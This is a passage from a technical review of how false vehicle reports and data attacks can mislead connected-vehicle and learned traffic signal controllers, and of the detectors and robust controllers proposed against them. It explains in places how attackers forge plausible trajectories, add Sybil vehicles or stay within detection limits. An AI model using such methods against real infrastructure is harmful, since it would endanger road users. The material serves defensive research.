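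If the controller is high-risk, Article 15 requires it to be accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. The supplier must take appropriate measures against attempts to exploit its weaknesses, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. False vehicle reports could count as such inputs. For systems that keep learning in use, the supplier must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. These requirements set no limit on added delay, so the supplier would have to decide what counts as adequate and be able to justify that decision.

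A city or road authority that uses such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If the authority controls the input data, it must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That last duty could cover a decision to feed a controller from phone reports.

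These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses on this list to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. European operators may have other obligations in the meantime. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers road authorities responsible for traffic management and operators of intelligent transport systems, except public bodies for which such work is non-essential. It requires them to report significant incidents and manage security risks, including unchanged default passwords as well as attacks on neural networks.

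In the United States, guidance is largely voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a general cybersecurity framework and an AI risk management framework, the second of which lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among its security concerns. The 2021 infrastructure law required the Federal Highway Administration to appoint a cyber coordinator and develop a tool to help transport authorities detect, respond to and recover from incidents. Stern and Kiani, whose work the US Department of Transportation funded, recommend securing the learning and control mechanisms of smart signals as well as their network protocols, but their recommendation is not policy. Neither federal framework sets a limit on the extra delay a signal may cause when someone feeds it false reports.

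## Detecting false reports before they reach the controller

A signal that relies on vehicle messages can screen them and ignore those that look false. A certificate identifies only the sender, so the screening has to judge whether the contents are true. Before the attack on I-SIG, Płaczek and Bernas (2017) looked for ways to detect Sybil vehicles in the data a signal receives, in *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control*. In 2018, Chen and colleagues recommended checking reports against sensors that the road operator controls. Later detectors either search the reports for odd behaviour or compare them with a second source.

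### Plausibility checks on a single vehicle

The simplest check compares a vehicle's successive messages. A car that reports a steady 10 metres per second should be 10 metres farther along after a second, and no car can stop from that speed in a tenth of a second. *WIP: Modeling and Detecting Falsified Vehicle Trajectories Under Data Spoofing Attacks* (Ying, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter version from 2019 that also looks for vehicles whose paths overlap.

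Plausibility checks work very well against careless forgeries. In a poster, Ying and colleagues report that one such check caught every false trajectory in six crude attacks, including one that reported random positions. But its accuracy was only 0.72 on a set of 348 trajectories that mixed honest driving with two sophisticated attacks. One was the late arrival that misleads I-SIG, and the other made a car seem to drift out of its lane. Since 203 of the trajectories were honest, labeling every trajectory honest would have given an accuracy of 0.58. If the check cleared all the honest vehicles, it caught only about a third of the false ones.

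Checking whether a vehicle's reported motion is plausible and consistent worked poorly because an attacker can run the same checks before sending anything. To forge a late arrival, Ying and colleagues used a program to search for a trajectory with the desired arrival time, gentle acceleration and a safe distance from neighbouring cars. Each message then agrees with the one before it. The only remaining oddity is that the forged car slows down while the car in front is still far away.

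Their own detector looks for unusual driving over a vehicle's whole trajectory. One version correctly classified 196 of the 203 honest trajectories and 144 of the 145 false ones, an accuracy of 97.7%. Two other versions made no mistakes, although they used only the average speed and the variation in how fast the car turned. The simulated attacks may therefore have been easy to distinguish from the simulated traffic. An attacker who knew that the detector used these two measures could try to match their values in honest driving.

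### Comparing a vehicle with the traffic around it

Huang, Feng and Liu (2021), in *A data-driven method for falsified vehicle trajectory identification by anomaly detection*, look for cars that behave differently from the surrounding traffic. They describe a car at each moment with a three-letter word, with one letter each for its gap to the connected car ahead, the difference in speed between the two, and its own speed. "Aka" describes a car in a queue, with a gap of less than 2 metres and almost no movement. "Zkh" describes a car travelling at about 15 metres per second with at least 50 metres of clear road ahead.

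A neural network adapted from language software learns which words occur together in ten hours of normal traffic. It places words from similar situations close together in an abstract space. For example, "aka" and "zkh" end up close because cars often drive freely towards a queue. The detector measures the average distance between each pair of trajectories, then merges similar ones into groups until the remaining groups are too far apart to merge. It treats the largest group as honest and all other trajectories as false.

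The team tested this on a simulated approach, with at most one false vehicle per signal cycle. The last type of false vehicle in the table was designed only to follow the traffic.

| Share of vehicles connected | Late arrivals caught | False queues caught | Goalless fakes caught | Honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 9.1% | 0.4–1.0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 100% | 48.8% | 3.1–3.6% |
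| 25% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 61.2% | 8.1–8.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the attacker's goal makes the false vehicle detectable. The better detection results for fakes without a goal in the lower rows are partly accidental. When few cars have radios, the training data rarely show one connected car close behind another, so even normal following looks unusual to the detector.

A check that vehicles move plausibly can also reduce harm without catching any attackers, because it prevents many attacks. The team inserted a false vehicle only if some trajectory could reach the goal within the limits on movement. With every vehicle connected, such a trajectory existed in 188 of 300 cycles for the late arrival and in 129 for the false queue.

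False alarms do little harm here, because the signal only discards some data. If a quarter of vehicles are connected and the detector wrongly flags 8% of them, the signal still receives data from 23% of all traffic. The balance between detection and false alarms depends heavily on the threshold for merging groups. With every vehicle connected, lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 let the detector catch all the late arrivals but raised the false alarm rate from 1.0% to 3.6%. At a threshold of 9, the detector caught fewer than a fifth of them.

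### Detecting the congestion instead

Xiang, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System*, detect attacks on I-SIG by looking for the congestion they cause. They train a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learn by competing with each other, on images of traffic situations vulnerable to false data, to predict whether a coming attack is likely to cause congestion. A separate network then tracks traffic flow over time to verify that congestion has occurred. The system reports an attack only if the two agree.

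Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms. If each network were wrong about one honest situation in ten, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about only one in a hundred. In practice, heavy traffic could easily cause both to make mistakes. Confirmation is also possible only once drivers are being delayed, so this method can shorten an attack but not prevent it. Xiang and colleagues report good accuracy and timeliness.

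### Cameras and traffic invariants

*Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2023) followed up the 2018 recommendation to use the operator's own sensors. A traffic camera can confirm that a reported car exists, but its range is only about 91 metres, while vehicle radios reach more than 300. The false vehicles in the attacks on I-SIG were usually near the far end of an approach, well beyond the camera's view.

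The detector therefore starts with the cars that the camera can see and works outwards. It relies on what the researchers call a traffic invariant, a regularity that normal drivers can be expected to follow. Theirs is Newell's car-following model, in which a driver copies the path of the car ahead after a short delay. The expected spacing is

$$s = v\tau + d$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ is the driver's delay, typically 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, and $d$ is the spacing when stopped, typically 6.0 to 9.6 metres. Suppose the camera confirms a car 80 metres from the intersection travelling at 10 metres per second. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and a stopped spacing of 7 metres, the next car should be at 80 + 15 + 7 = 102 metres. If a connected car reports 105 metres, its suspicion score is 3. The detector then uses the estimate for that car to judge the one behind it.

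When no vehicle is close ahead, the model predicts that the driver will travel at the speed limit, and the score depends on how much the reported speed differs from that prediction. Both 2018 attacks are suspicious on this measure because they involve a car that crawls or stands still on an open road.

A vehicle that reports slowing down may really be slowing for an unconnected car beyond the camera's view. The detector waits for such cars to drive into view, then calculates where they must have been earlier.

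Some honest drivers also break the model, for instance when they change lanes. The second step therefore tests whether a suspicious vehicle is harmful as well as odd. For each of the five most suspicious vehicles, the detector deletes the vehicle's report and runs I-SIG's planner again. It flags vehicle $k$ if

$$\frac{F(X) - F(X \setminus \{k\})}{F(X)} \ge \epsilon$$

where $X$ is the set of reports, $F$ is the total delay that I-SIG predicts, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. A false late arrival that holds up a whole queue on the side road would stand out.

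In simulations of the 2018 attacks, the false vehicle had the highest suspicion score in 89% to 93% of traffic snapshots and was always among the top five. The next table shows how often the full detector found the false vehicle in attacked snapshots, at different false-alarm rates in honest snapshots.

| Share connected | Attack | 7% false alarms | 5% | 3% | 1% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
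| 100% | Late arrival | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | False queue | 100% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| 50% | False queue | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 78.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | False queue | 95.4% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 69.6% | 0% |

A 4,000-second run contained about 70 to 140 snapshots, so a 7% rate would mean roughly five to ten false alarms in a little over an hour. One typical cause is an honest driver who stops in an empty lane while waiting to merge into the queue beside it. I-SIG then treats the empty lane as full of unconnected cars, so deleting the report improves the plan.

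Errors in the camera's measurements made little difference, even when Shen and colleagues made them three times their usual size. The false vehicles were usually more than 18 metres from where the model predicted they would be, while the typical position error was 1.7 metres.

Live detection is harder because the detector can't wait long for unconnected cars to come into view. The calculations took up to 15.58 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The shortest I-SIG stage lasts 22 seconds, which left about 6 seconds for waiting. In the worst case, with half the vehicles connected, the short wait raised the false alarm rate by 5 percentage points at the same 98.1% detection rate.

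The detector's result can therefore arrive after the signal has acted on the false report. Shen and colleagues consider this acceptable because congestion from these attacks takes about 18 minutes to build. A signal that chooses a phase every 10 seconds, like the one in Cologne, would make about two more decisions before the detector finished.

The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the detector. They reused the 2018 attacks, which were designed for a system without one. An informed attacker could put a false car where the model predicts a real one, such as just behind a queue that extends past the camera's view. This would probably cause less delay than a late arrival or a long false queue, but the tests don't show how much less.

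The second step can also miss a group of fakes, because it removes only one vehicle at a time. At the toy intersection, 11 fakes on the north approach bring its reported queue to 15, against 9 on the east. Deleting any one of them leaves 14, so the north still goes first and no single fake appears responsible. If one fake automated vehicle had reported the other ten, the detector could delete that sender's whole list at once, but this wouldn't work for 11 separate Sybil identities. A learned signal would require changes to the second step, because a neural policy chooses a phase without predicting total delay.

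*Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, a University of Washington dissertation, supports the emphasis on independent data. With secure data from roadside infrastructure, a simple off-the-shelf anomaly detector was effective against several stealthy attacks, including attacks on queue-length estimates.

### When several vehicles see the same road

Cooperative perception allows another check, because honest vehicles that can see the same spot should agree about what is there. This check requires data on which areas each vehicle could see, since a reported car that is missing from an honest vehicle's list may be out of range or hidden behind a lorry rather than nonexistent. Even a clear contradiction between two vehicles doesn't show which report is false. In research on automated driving, the receiving car usually compares the others' reports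 with what its own sensors detect. A signal with a roadside camera or lidar could do the same. Without one, it could accept the majority report, but an attacker with enough identities could outnumber the honest vehicles.

A fake vehicle is hardest to detect where no other observer can see its reported position. In the 2022 lidar simulation, more than half of the real cars were not observed at all, even when 5% of vehicles were automated.

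Newer attacks weaken these checks even where views overlap. Uncompromised sensors never agree perfectly, so a consensus check has to allow some disagreement, and an attacker can try to stay within that limit. *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that preserves enough agreement to pass for a helpful participant while misleading the victim. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) presents an attack that learns from the shared data where and when a defence is weakest, and that reduced the success rates of leading defences by up to 62%.

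*From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) presents SOMBRA, an attack that hides real objects instead of adding false ones and succeeded in 99% of cases. The paper's proposed defence, LUCIA, gives less weight to data from untrustworthy senders and worked against about 95% of the attacks on specific objects.

The researchers tested these attacks on perception for automated driving, not on traffic signals. The attacks exploit systems that combine the internal outputs of several vehicles' neural networks, whereas the signal that Li and colleagues attacked appears to receive finished detections. If a future signal used those internal outputs instead, an attacker might be able to hide real cars from it. Saleh and colleagues ruled this out for false reports, so their definition of a realizable attack might then be too narrow.

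### What 96% accuracy means when attacks are rare

Zhang, Mao and Feng (2026), in *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks*, describe a roadside detector that doesn't depend on what vehicles report. It tracks pairs of vehicles at a roundabout and predicts how they would normally move, and a second program compares the prediction with their actual movement. The detector looks for cars that drive dangerously because someone has interfered with their cameras or radio links. It isn't designed to find false reports to a signal, although the same sensors could help expose them.

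The data consist of 278 pairs of real trajectories from Ann Arbor, Michigan. Zhang and colleagues calculated how an attack would have changed each one and kept the cases in which two vehicles came within half a second of a collision. In live operation, the detector caught 36 of 38 camera attacks and raised one false alarm in 37 normal cases (96% accuracy). It caught 26 of 28 radio attacks and raised two false alarms in 28 normal cases (92.86% accuracy). On average, it detected camera attacks 1.4 seconds before the danger point, but radio attacks only 0.4 seconds before.

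These test sets are very small. With one false alarm in 37 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from less than 0.1% to about 14%. Selecting near-collisions may also have made the attacks easier to recognize. A federal summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System Achieved up to 96 Percent* (2026), says the data came from a signalized intersection, but the original report describes a roundabout.

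About half of the test cases were attacks, which would be wildly untypical of a real street. If a fraction $p$ of vehicles are attacking, and the detector flags a fraction $t$ of attackers and a fraction $f$ of honest vehicles, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

If 100,000 vehicles passed a detector and 100 of them were attacking, the error rates from the camera test imply that it would catch about 95 attackers and flag about 2,700 honest drivers. About one in 30 alarms would be correct, or about one in 78 with the error rates from the radio test. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

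The first detector would have to flag fewer than one honest vehicle in 1,000 for half of its alarms to be genuine. A test would need thousands of normal cases to show whether a detector is that good, so 37 is too few.

Checking each vehicle more than once helps if the errors are independent. If the detector checked each vehicle three times and raised an alarm only when it flagged the vehicle every time, it would still catch about 85 of the 100 attackers and raise only about two false alarms. But a car that looks odd because it is waiting to change lanes will probably still look odd a few seconds later, so the real improvement would be smaller.

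The harm from false alarms also depends on the response to them. Ignoring one car's report for a few seconds does little damage, so a signal could tolerate many false alarms. Revoking a driver's certificates on the same evidence would be unreasonable when 29 of every 30 alarms are false.

### Training a detector against an attacker that learns

A detector trained on known attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) addresses this problem by training an attacker and a detector against each other, though for navigation apps rather than traffic signals. The attacker inflates the travel times that the apps receive for certain roads so that drivers take slower routes. The detector uses recent travel times to decide at each step whether to raise an alarm.

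Checking for fake vehicles at random can limit delay better than checking predictably. Suppose, as an invented example, that a defender can check only one of two places in each interval. Fakes near the stop line cause 90 vehicle-seconds of delay if unchecked, and fakes farther back cause 30. If the defender always checks near the stop line, the attacker places the fakes farther back and causes 30 vehicle-seconds of delay every time. If the defender instead checks near the stop line at random 75% of the time and farther back otherwise, the expected delay is 90 × 0.25 = 22.5 vehicle-seconds for fakes near the line and 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 for fakes farther back. The attacker can't increase the expected delay by switching places, even if they know the percentages.

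This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own. Eghtesad and colleagues approximate one for a much larger game. They begin with an attacker that does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm. In each round, they calculate the best mix of the policies each side has so far, then use PPO to train a new attacker against the detector's mix and a new detector against the attacker's. The rounds continue until the strategies settle.

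The attacker has no fixed budget, but larger changes are more likely to trigger an alarm, and a correct alarm stops the attack permanently. The detector receives a penalty for each false alarm, so it has a reason not to raise one at every step.

The team tested the method on two artificial road networks and on a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 intersections. Against the trained attacker, the detector did 4%, 34% and 14% better than the best alternative on the three networks. It also remained effective against two simpler attacks that weren't used in its training. The paper reports figures of 35%, 24% and 38% for the detector's overall effect, but it is unclear whether these are the increase in travel time that remained or the share of that increase that the detector prevented. The results cover travel time but not the share of attacks caught or the rate of false alarms.

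Correctly flagging an attacker once might not end an attack on a traffic signal, because an attacker with several identities could return under a different one. A detector trained for traffic signals would have to account for this.

### When a false report looks exactly like a true one

Better training can't help if nothing in the reports distinguishes true from false. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that honest traffic produces a certain set of reports $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that traffic with fakes in it does. For any detector that uses only the reports,

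$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}) - \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no attack}) \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x) - P(x)|$$

If the two distributions are the same, the right-hand side is zero. A detector that flags 1% of honest traffic can then catch at most 1% of attacks, however large its neural network is.

The goalless fakes that Huang, Feng and Liu tested came close to this limit. With every vehicle connected, their detector caught 9.1% of the fakes and flagged 0.4% of honest vehicles. The detector did better than chance because the fakes followed Newell's model, while the simulated drivers followed a slightly different model. An attacker who copied recorded trajectories might remove that difference.

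Fake cars that behave normally can still change the decision of a signal that responds to the number of vehicles. At the toy intersection, six extra cars on the north approach do this even if each one drives up and joins the queue normally. The main objection, that such fakes may be harmless, is therefore much weaker for this kind of signal. It is reasonable for I-SIG, where the most damaging reports describe a car that crawls along an open road or stops far from any queue.

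Six extra cars may not stand out either. In Huang, Feng and Liu's study, each lane of the simulated approach received 500 vehicles per hour, or about 21 per 150-second cycle. If cars arrive independently, genuine traffic would exceed that average by six or more in roughly one cycle in nine. An attacker who added six cars in every cycle would be easier to notice, since the surplus after ten cycles would be about four times the normal variation. But detecting this would require a precise estimate of usual demand, and real demand also rises when a football match ends or a nearby road closes.

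An independent sensor can distinguish a real car from a fake one because a fake car reflects no light and crosses no wire in the road. Even a loop detector at the stop line would help. If every car has a radio and the reports show ten cars leaving the north approach while the loop counts four, six of the reported cars didn't exist. This evidence comes only after the signal has wasted green time on the fake cars. It is also weaker when some cars have no radio. If six cars without radios leave along with four that have them, the loop counts ten, which matches the reports even though six of them were false.

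A sensor used to check vehicle reports must also be secure. *Secure Traffic Lights* (2020) considers an attacker who replays old readings from a loop detector. These readings can look normal because they were once genuine, but they no longer describe the traffic on the road. If the attacker controls both the loop and the vehicle reports, comparing the two cannot show whether either is accurate.

Vehicle reports are most useful on stretches of road that the signal's own sensors don't cover, which is also where false reports are hardest to detect. If a city installed enough cameras to check every report, it could count the cars directly and would have much less need for the reports.

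## Controllers built to withstand false reports

Fake vehicles that behave like real ones can get past any detector that relies only on vehicle reports. Since 2021, some researchers have therefore tried to limit the harm false data does once it reaches the controller. Most have tested their defences with numerical noise or missing readings, and good results in those tests may not carry over to fake vehicles.

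### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks while it learns. The aim is to find the policy that does best under the worst attack:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\delta\in C}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $s_t$ is the true traffic state, $\delta_t$ is the false part of the report, and $C$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. This is a minimax problem because the attacker minimizes the reward that the policy maximizes. Training usually alternates between improving the attacker against the current policy and improving the policy against the new attacker.

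A policy that learns to discount reports of long queues will also neglect real queues that look the same as fake ones, because the reports are its only input.

Suppose the reports at the toy intersection show 10 vehicles on the north approach and 4 on the east. Either all 10 north vehicles are real, or one is real and nine are fake. To keep the example short, assume that the signal chooses correctly after its first decision. The table gives the total delay in vehicle-seconds.

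| First green | North queue real | Nine of the ten fake |
|---|---|---|
| North (trusts the report) | 130 | 40 |
| East (distrusts it) | 150 | 10 |

Trusting a report adds 30 vehicle-seconds of delay if the queue is fake, while distrusting it adds 20 if the queue is real. Distrust therefore reduces average delay only if more than 40% of such reports are false. A policy that met an attack in half of these cases during training could learn to distrust the reports and serve the east first. On a street where one such report in 1,000 is false, this would add 19,980 vehicle-seconds of delay per 1,000 reports, while trusting every report would add 30.

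Training with fewer attacks reduces the drawbacks of robust training but also weakens the protection, so the designer has to guess how common attacks will be. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this trade-off for traffic signals. Saleh and colleagues leave robust training to future work and recommend testing it against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

*A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that used adversarial regularization to smooth a signal's policy, so that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. That should help against the gradient-sign attack, which changed each input by 0.007. But 20 fake cars in a lane change the Cologne signal's input by 0.5, about 71 times as much, and a policy smooth enough to ignore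 a change that large would hardly respond to real queues.

### Acting on a suspicion

A controller can avoid most of this cost if it becomes cautious only when it suspects an attack. The defence that Haydari and colleagues proposed in 2021 supplies the suspicion and leaves the policy unchanged. It combines two detectors that follow the input over time with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data and does so badly when the data are abnormal. As Haydari and colleagues explain in their project report, the autoencoder's part works much like a cumulative sum test:

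$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

Here $z_t$ measures how unusual the current input looks, $k$ is an allowance for normal variation, and the alarm sounds when the running total $g_t$ reaches a threshold. In an invented example, unaltered inputs score 0.2, attacked inputs score 0.6, the allowance is 0.4 and the threshold is 2. Under a constant attack, the total rises by 0.2 per decision and reaches the threshold after ten decisions, or 100 seconds at the Cologne signal's pace. If the attacker alters only one decision in 20, the total returns to zero before the next altered decision and the alarm never sounds.

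The combined detector, which doesn't assume a particular type of attack, performed best against both the gradient-sign and saliency attacks, at one intersection and at several. An alarm can shorten queues only if the controller or an operator acts on it.

The journal version of *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq, 2023) presents a controller that responds to a suspected coordinated Sybil attack by treating its choice as a minimax game and picking the decision whose worst case is least bad. In the toy example above, the worst extra delay is 30 vehicle-seconds for choosing the north and 20 for choosing the east, so a controller that compared extra delay would choose the east.

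In tests on traffic data from Montréal, the method reduced time loss at the attacked intersections by about 48.9%. That would almost reverse an attack that doubled time loss, but reversing one that tripled it would take a 67% reduction. The figure also doesn't include how much the cautious decisions worsen traffic during a false alarm.

Programmed controllers can be redesigned in similar ways. *Security Vulnerabilities and Protection Algorithms for Backpressure-Based Traffic Signal Control* (Yen, Ghosal and colleagues, 2021) proposed two protected versions of backpressure control, one based on an auction. Both reduced the harm from vehicles that misreported their arrival times and from vehicles that switched off their radios to hide from the signal.

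### Rebuilding the traffic state

Another defense cleans the policy's input without changing the policy. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simulated highway driver under the gradient-sign attack. They passed each input through three filters and averaged the results. The driver's mean reward rose from 5.87 to 18.38, compared with 30.63 without an attack, and its collision rate fell from 0.50 to 0.09.

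MDRC is the most thoroughly tested defence of this type for traffic signals. Li and colleagues, who also ran the random-noise tests in Jinan and Hangzhou, published it in September 2026. After a separate detector flags the data, MDRC estimates the true traffic state and passes the estimate to the existing controller, which can be learned or programmed.

MDRC uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to honest traffic states and the network learns to predict that noise. In operation, the network treats the suspect state as a noisy one and removes the noise in steps. Without an optional random term, one step is

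$$\hat x=\frac{x_j-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_j}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_j}},\qquad x_{j-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{j-1}}\,\hat x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{j-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

Here $x_j$ is the state with $j$ steps to go, $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, and $\hat x$ is the current estimate of the clean state. The number $\bar\alpha_j$ comes from a fixed schedule and approaches 1 as the noise disappears. Suppose one input is 4.6, the predicted noise is 1 and $\bar\alpha_j$ is 0.64. The estimate is (4.6 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 5. If the next value in the schedule is 0.81, the input becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.44 × 1 = 4.94, and the process repeats. The network also receives recent traffic states and the previous signal phase, which help it estimate what the current state should be.

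When sensors fail, MDRC keeps the readings it still has and generates only the missing ones. It combines the two sets at every step so that the generated values fit the known ones.

An earlier diffusion model, *DiffLight* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), controls signals when data are missing. Another, *RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), restores both attacked and missing data but needs a separate model for each city. MDRC trains one shared model on several cities with a method called Reptile, which tunes a copy of the model to each city, then moves the shared parameters a tenth of the way towards the average of the copies. The resulting model can adapt to a new city with as few as 50 to 100 samples.

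Li and colleagues tested MDRC in the simulator CityFlow on three traffic datasets from Jinan, two from Hangzhou and two from New York. Under attack, average travel time was 6.77% lower than with RobustLight, and when sensors failed it was 12.75% lower. The gain over no defence was usually larger, but results varied widely, as these travel times in seconds show. CoLight and MPLight are learned controllers.

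| Dataset, controller and problem | Fixed-time | No defence | RobustLight | MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1, CoLight, attack on value estimates | 428 | 521 | 388 | 286 |
| Hangzhou 1, MPLight, attack on actions | 496 | 314 | 318 | 331 |
| Hangzhou 1, MPLight, half the sensors lost | 496 | 868 | 825 | 395 |
| Jinan 2, max pressure, half the sensors lost | 369 | 1,210 | 756 | 912 |

In the second row, repairing the data made journeys slightly longer than leaving them alone.

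The attacks in these tests add numerical noise to the data and do not include invented vehicles. A diffusion model is well suited to removing noise because noisy inputs don't look like real traffic. Ten fake cars in a northbound lane do look like an ordinary queue, so the model may not remove them. Its inputs include the recent states and the last phase, so it might detect a fake queue that never shrinks during a green, but the researchers did not test this.

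The sensor tests may be more relevant to false reports. If a detector could identify which approach the fakes were on, the signal could discard all reports from that approach and let MDRC compensate for the missing data. This would resemble the tests in which one of four approaches lost its sensor. In those tests, MDRC with CoLight reduced travel time by 2.5% to 17% on the five Jinan and Hangzhou datasets, compared with no defence.

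MDRC also depends on the detector. In the main tests, the researchers applied MDRC to all the corrupted data without using a detector. In another test, half the readings were missing and a simulated detector found only some of the gaps. Average travel time in the first Jinan dataset fell from 704 seconds to 485 when the detector found 60% of the gaps and to 386 when it found 80%. The simulated detector never raised a false alarm, so the test doesn't show how much harm MDRC does when it tries to repair data that was never corrupted.

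### The hardware test

Li and colleagues also connected their system to equipment at a real intersection in an unnamed city. Four roadside radars sent vehicle detections to a small computer in the field, which passed them by optical fibre to a server. A learned controller on the server recommended a phase every second, and a commercial signal controller enforced the timing rules. Over 9.16 hours, a decision was available in 99.79% of cycles, and no recommendation fell outside the signal plan.

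The researchers timed MDRC separately on the same class of server. It took about 28 milliseconds and the rest of the control path took about 10, for a total of 38 milliseconds, or under 4% of the one-second cycle. On the simulated networks, MDRC needed between 32 and 162 milliseconds, while RobustLight needed up to 1.5 seconds. Either would be fast enough for signal decisions made every 10 seconds.

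In another experiment, the researchers took an hour of real readings from 12 detector channels and hid half of them. MDRC recovered much of the hidden pattern. These tests show that the method can run on practical hardware and fill gaps in real data. They don't show that it can stop an attack on a working signal, because the equipment used radar instead of vehicle messages and nobody attacked it.

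### Unusual traffic and false traffic

Researchers also call a controller robust if it copes with unfamiliar demand or a blocked lane, but that is a different ability from withstanding false reports. The signal should act on the unusual but true reports that follow a crash and ignore the false ones sent during an attack. A policy that has learned to respond quickly to a sudden queue might even be easier to fool with a fake one.

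Pei and colleagues use a minimax method in which the adversary chooses the traffic demand and all the reports are true. As the policy improves, the adversary keeps shifting the training towards the demand patterns that the policy handles worst. For a PPO controller on a network based on Monaco, this reduced the longest queues among the tested patterns by 74.39% and average queues by 75.45%. The large gain in average queues suggests that the original policy had plenty of room for improvement. Training against false reports could still worsen performance in average traffic.

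*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) simulated blocked lanes, with drivers who slowed down, changed lanes or took another route. Several learned controllers that did well in stable traffic did much worse during these incidents. Training with incidents helped only if the controller was explicitly told that an incident was happening. A controller may likewise need an explicit warning of an attack.

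Stern and Kiani present a change to the training reward as part of a defence against false data. They first rewarded each signal for conditions across the whole network, which gave it a lot of irrelevant information about distant intersections. When they limited the reward to conditions at the signal and its immediate neighbours, fewer vehicles had to stop.

A local reward mainly helps with scaling. The researchers compared the two rewards only at an average false count of 0.11, while their attacks used averages from 1 to 5. They found the greatest benefit when noise was low, but a defence needs to help most when noise is high. A local reward can produce a better policy, but the trained policy still receives the same false counts.

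### Limits on green time and on each sender

A maximum green time limits the damage from any single decision, whatever the reports contain. Feng and colleagues attacked I-SIG with the maximum set to 30 seconds. If one vehicle departs every two seconds, a false queue of 15 vehicles is enough to trigger the full 30 seconds, and a longer false queue does not extend the green.

Even with the limit, the attack increased delay. With half of vehicles connected, false queues raised average delay by 8.7% and false late arrivals raised it by 17.6%. With every vehicle connected, false late arrivals raised it by 23.0%. A false late arrival did more harm because it could extend two successive greens to the maximum, while a false queue could extend only the first. The attacker could also repeat the attack in every cycle.

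Suppose the toy signal must change after a set time if anyone is waiting on the other road. A shorter time limit gives more protection against an attack but causes more delay when there is none. In the example with an attack, 4 real cars are on the north road and 9 are on the east, and the attacker keeps 10 fake cars on the north road throughout. In the example without an attack, 20 real cars are on the north road and 1 is on the east.

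| Longest green | Total delay under attack | Total delay on the honest day |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | The east never gets a green | 340 vehicle-seconds |
| 20 seconds | 300 vehicle-seconds | 420 vehicle-seconds |
| 10 seconds | 170 vehicle-seconds | 460 vehicle-seconds |

The 10-second limit nearly halves the delay under attack compared with the 20-second limit, but raises delay on the day without false reports by 35% compared with no limit. Engineers could set different limits for different times of day, since a long green is easier to justify during a rush hour when most traffic is known to travel in one direction.

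Limits on what each sender can report have received less attention, and apparently nobody has tested one on a learned signal controller. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether a queue grows faster than is physically possible. If at most one car can enter a lane every two seconds, an attacker would need 20 seconds to add ten fake cars to it, but could keep them there afterwards.

A signal could also act on the reports only when a single sender could not have changed the outcome. Suppose one sender can add at most five vehicles to the count, and the toy signal follows the reported queues only if one is longer by more than five vehicles. Otherwise, the two roads take turns. A lone attacker can then force the roads to take turns but can't make the signal give priority to the shorter queue. With 4 cars on the north road and 9 on the east, the worst result is 170 vehicle-seconds.

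A drawback of this protection is that, even when all reports are honest, the signal takes turns whenever the queues are within five vehicles of each other. The required lead grows with the number of identities an attacker might hold. With four identities it would be 20 vehicles, so the signal would rarely use the reports.

### When to fall back on fixed timing

A signal can avoid false reports by ignoring all vehicle reports and running a fixed plan. Nguyen and colleagues mention a 2024 design by Jiang and colleagues that switches to a simple cyclic policy when its data is poor. Whether switching helps depends on how good the fallback plan is.

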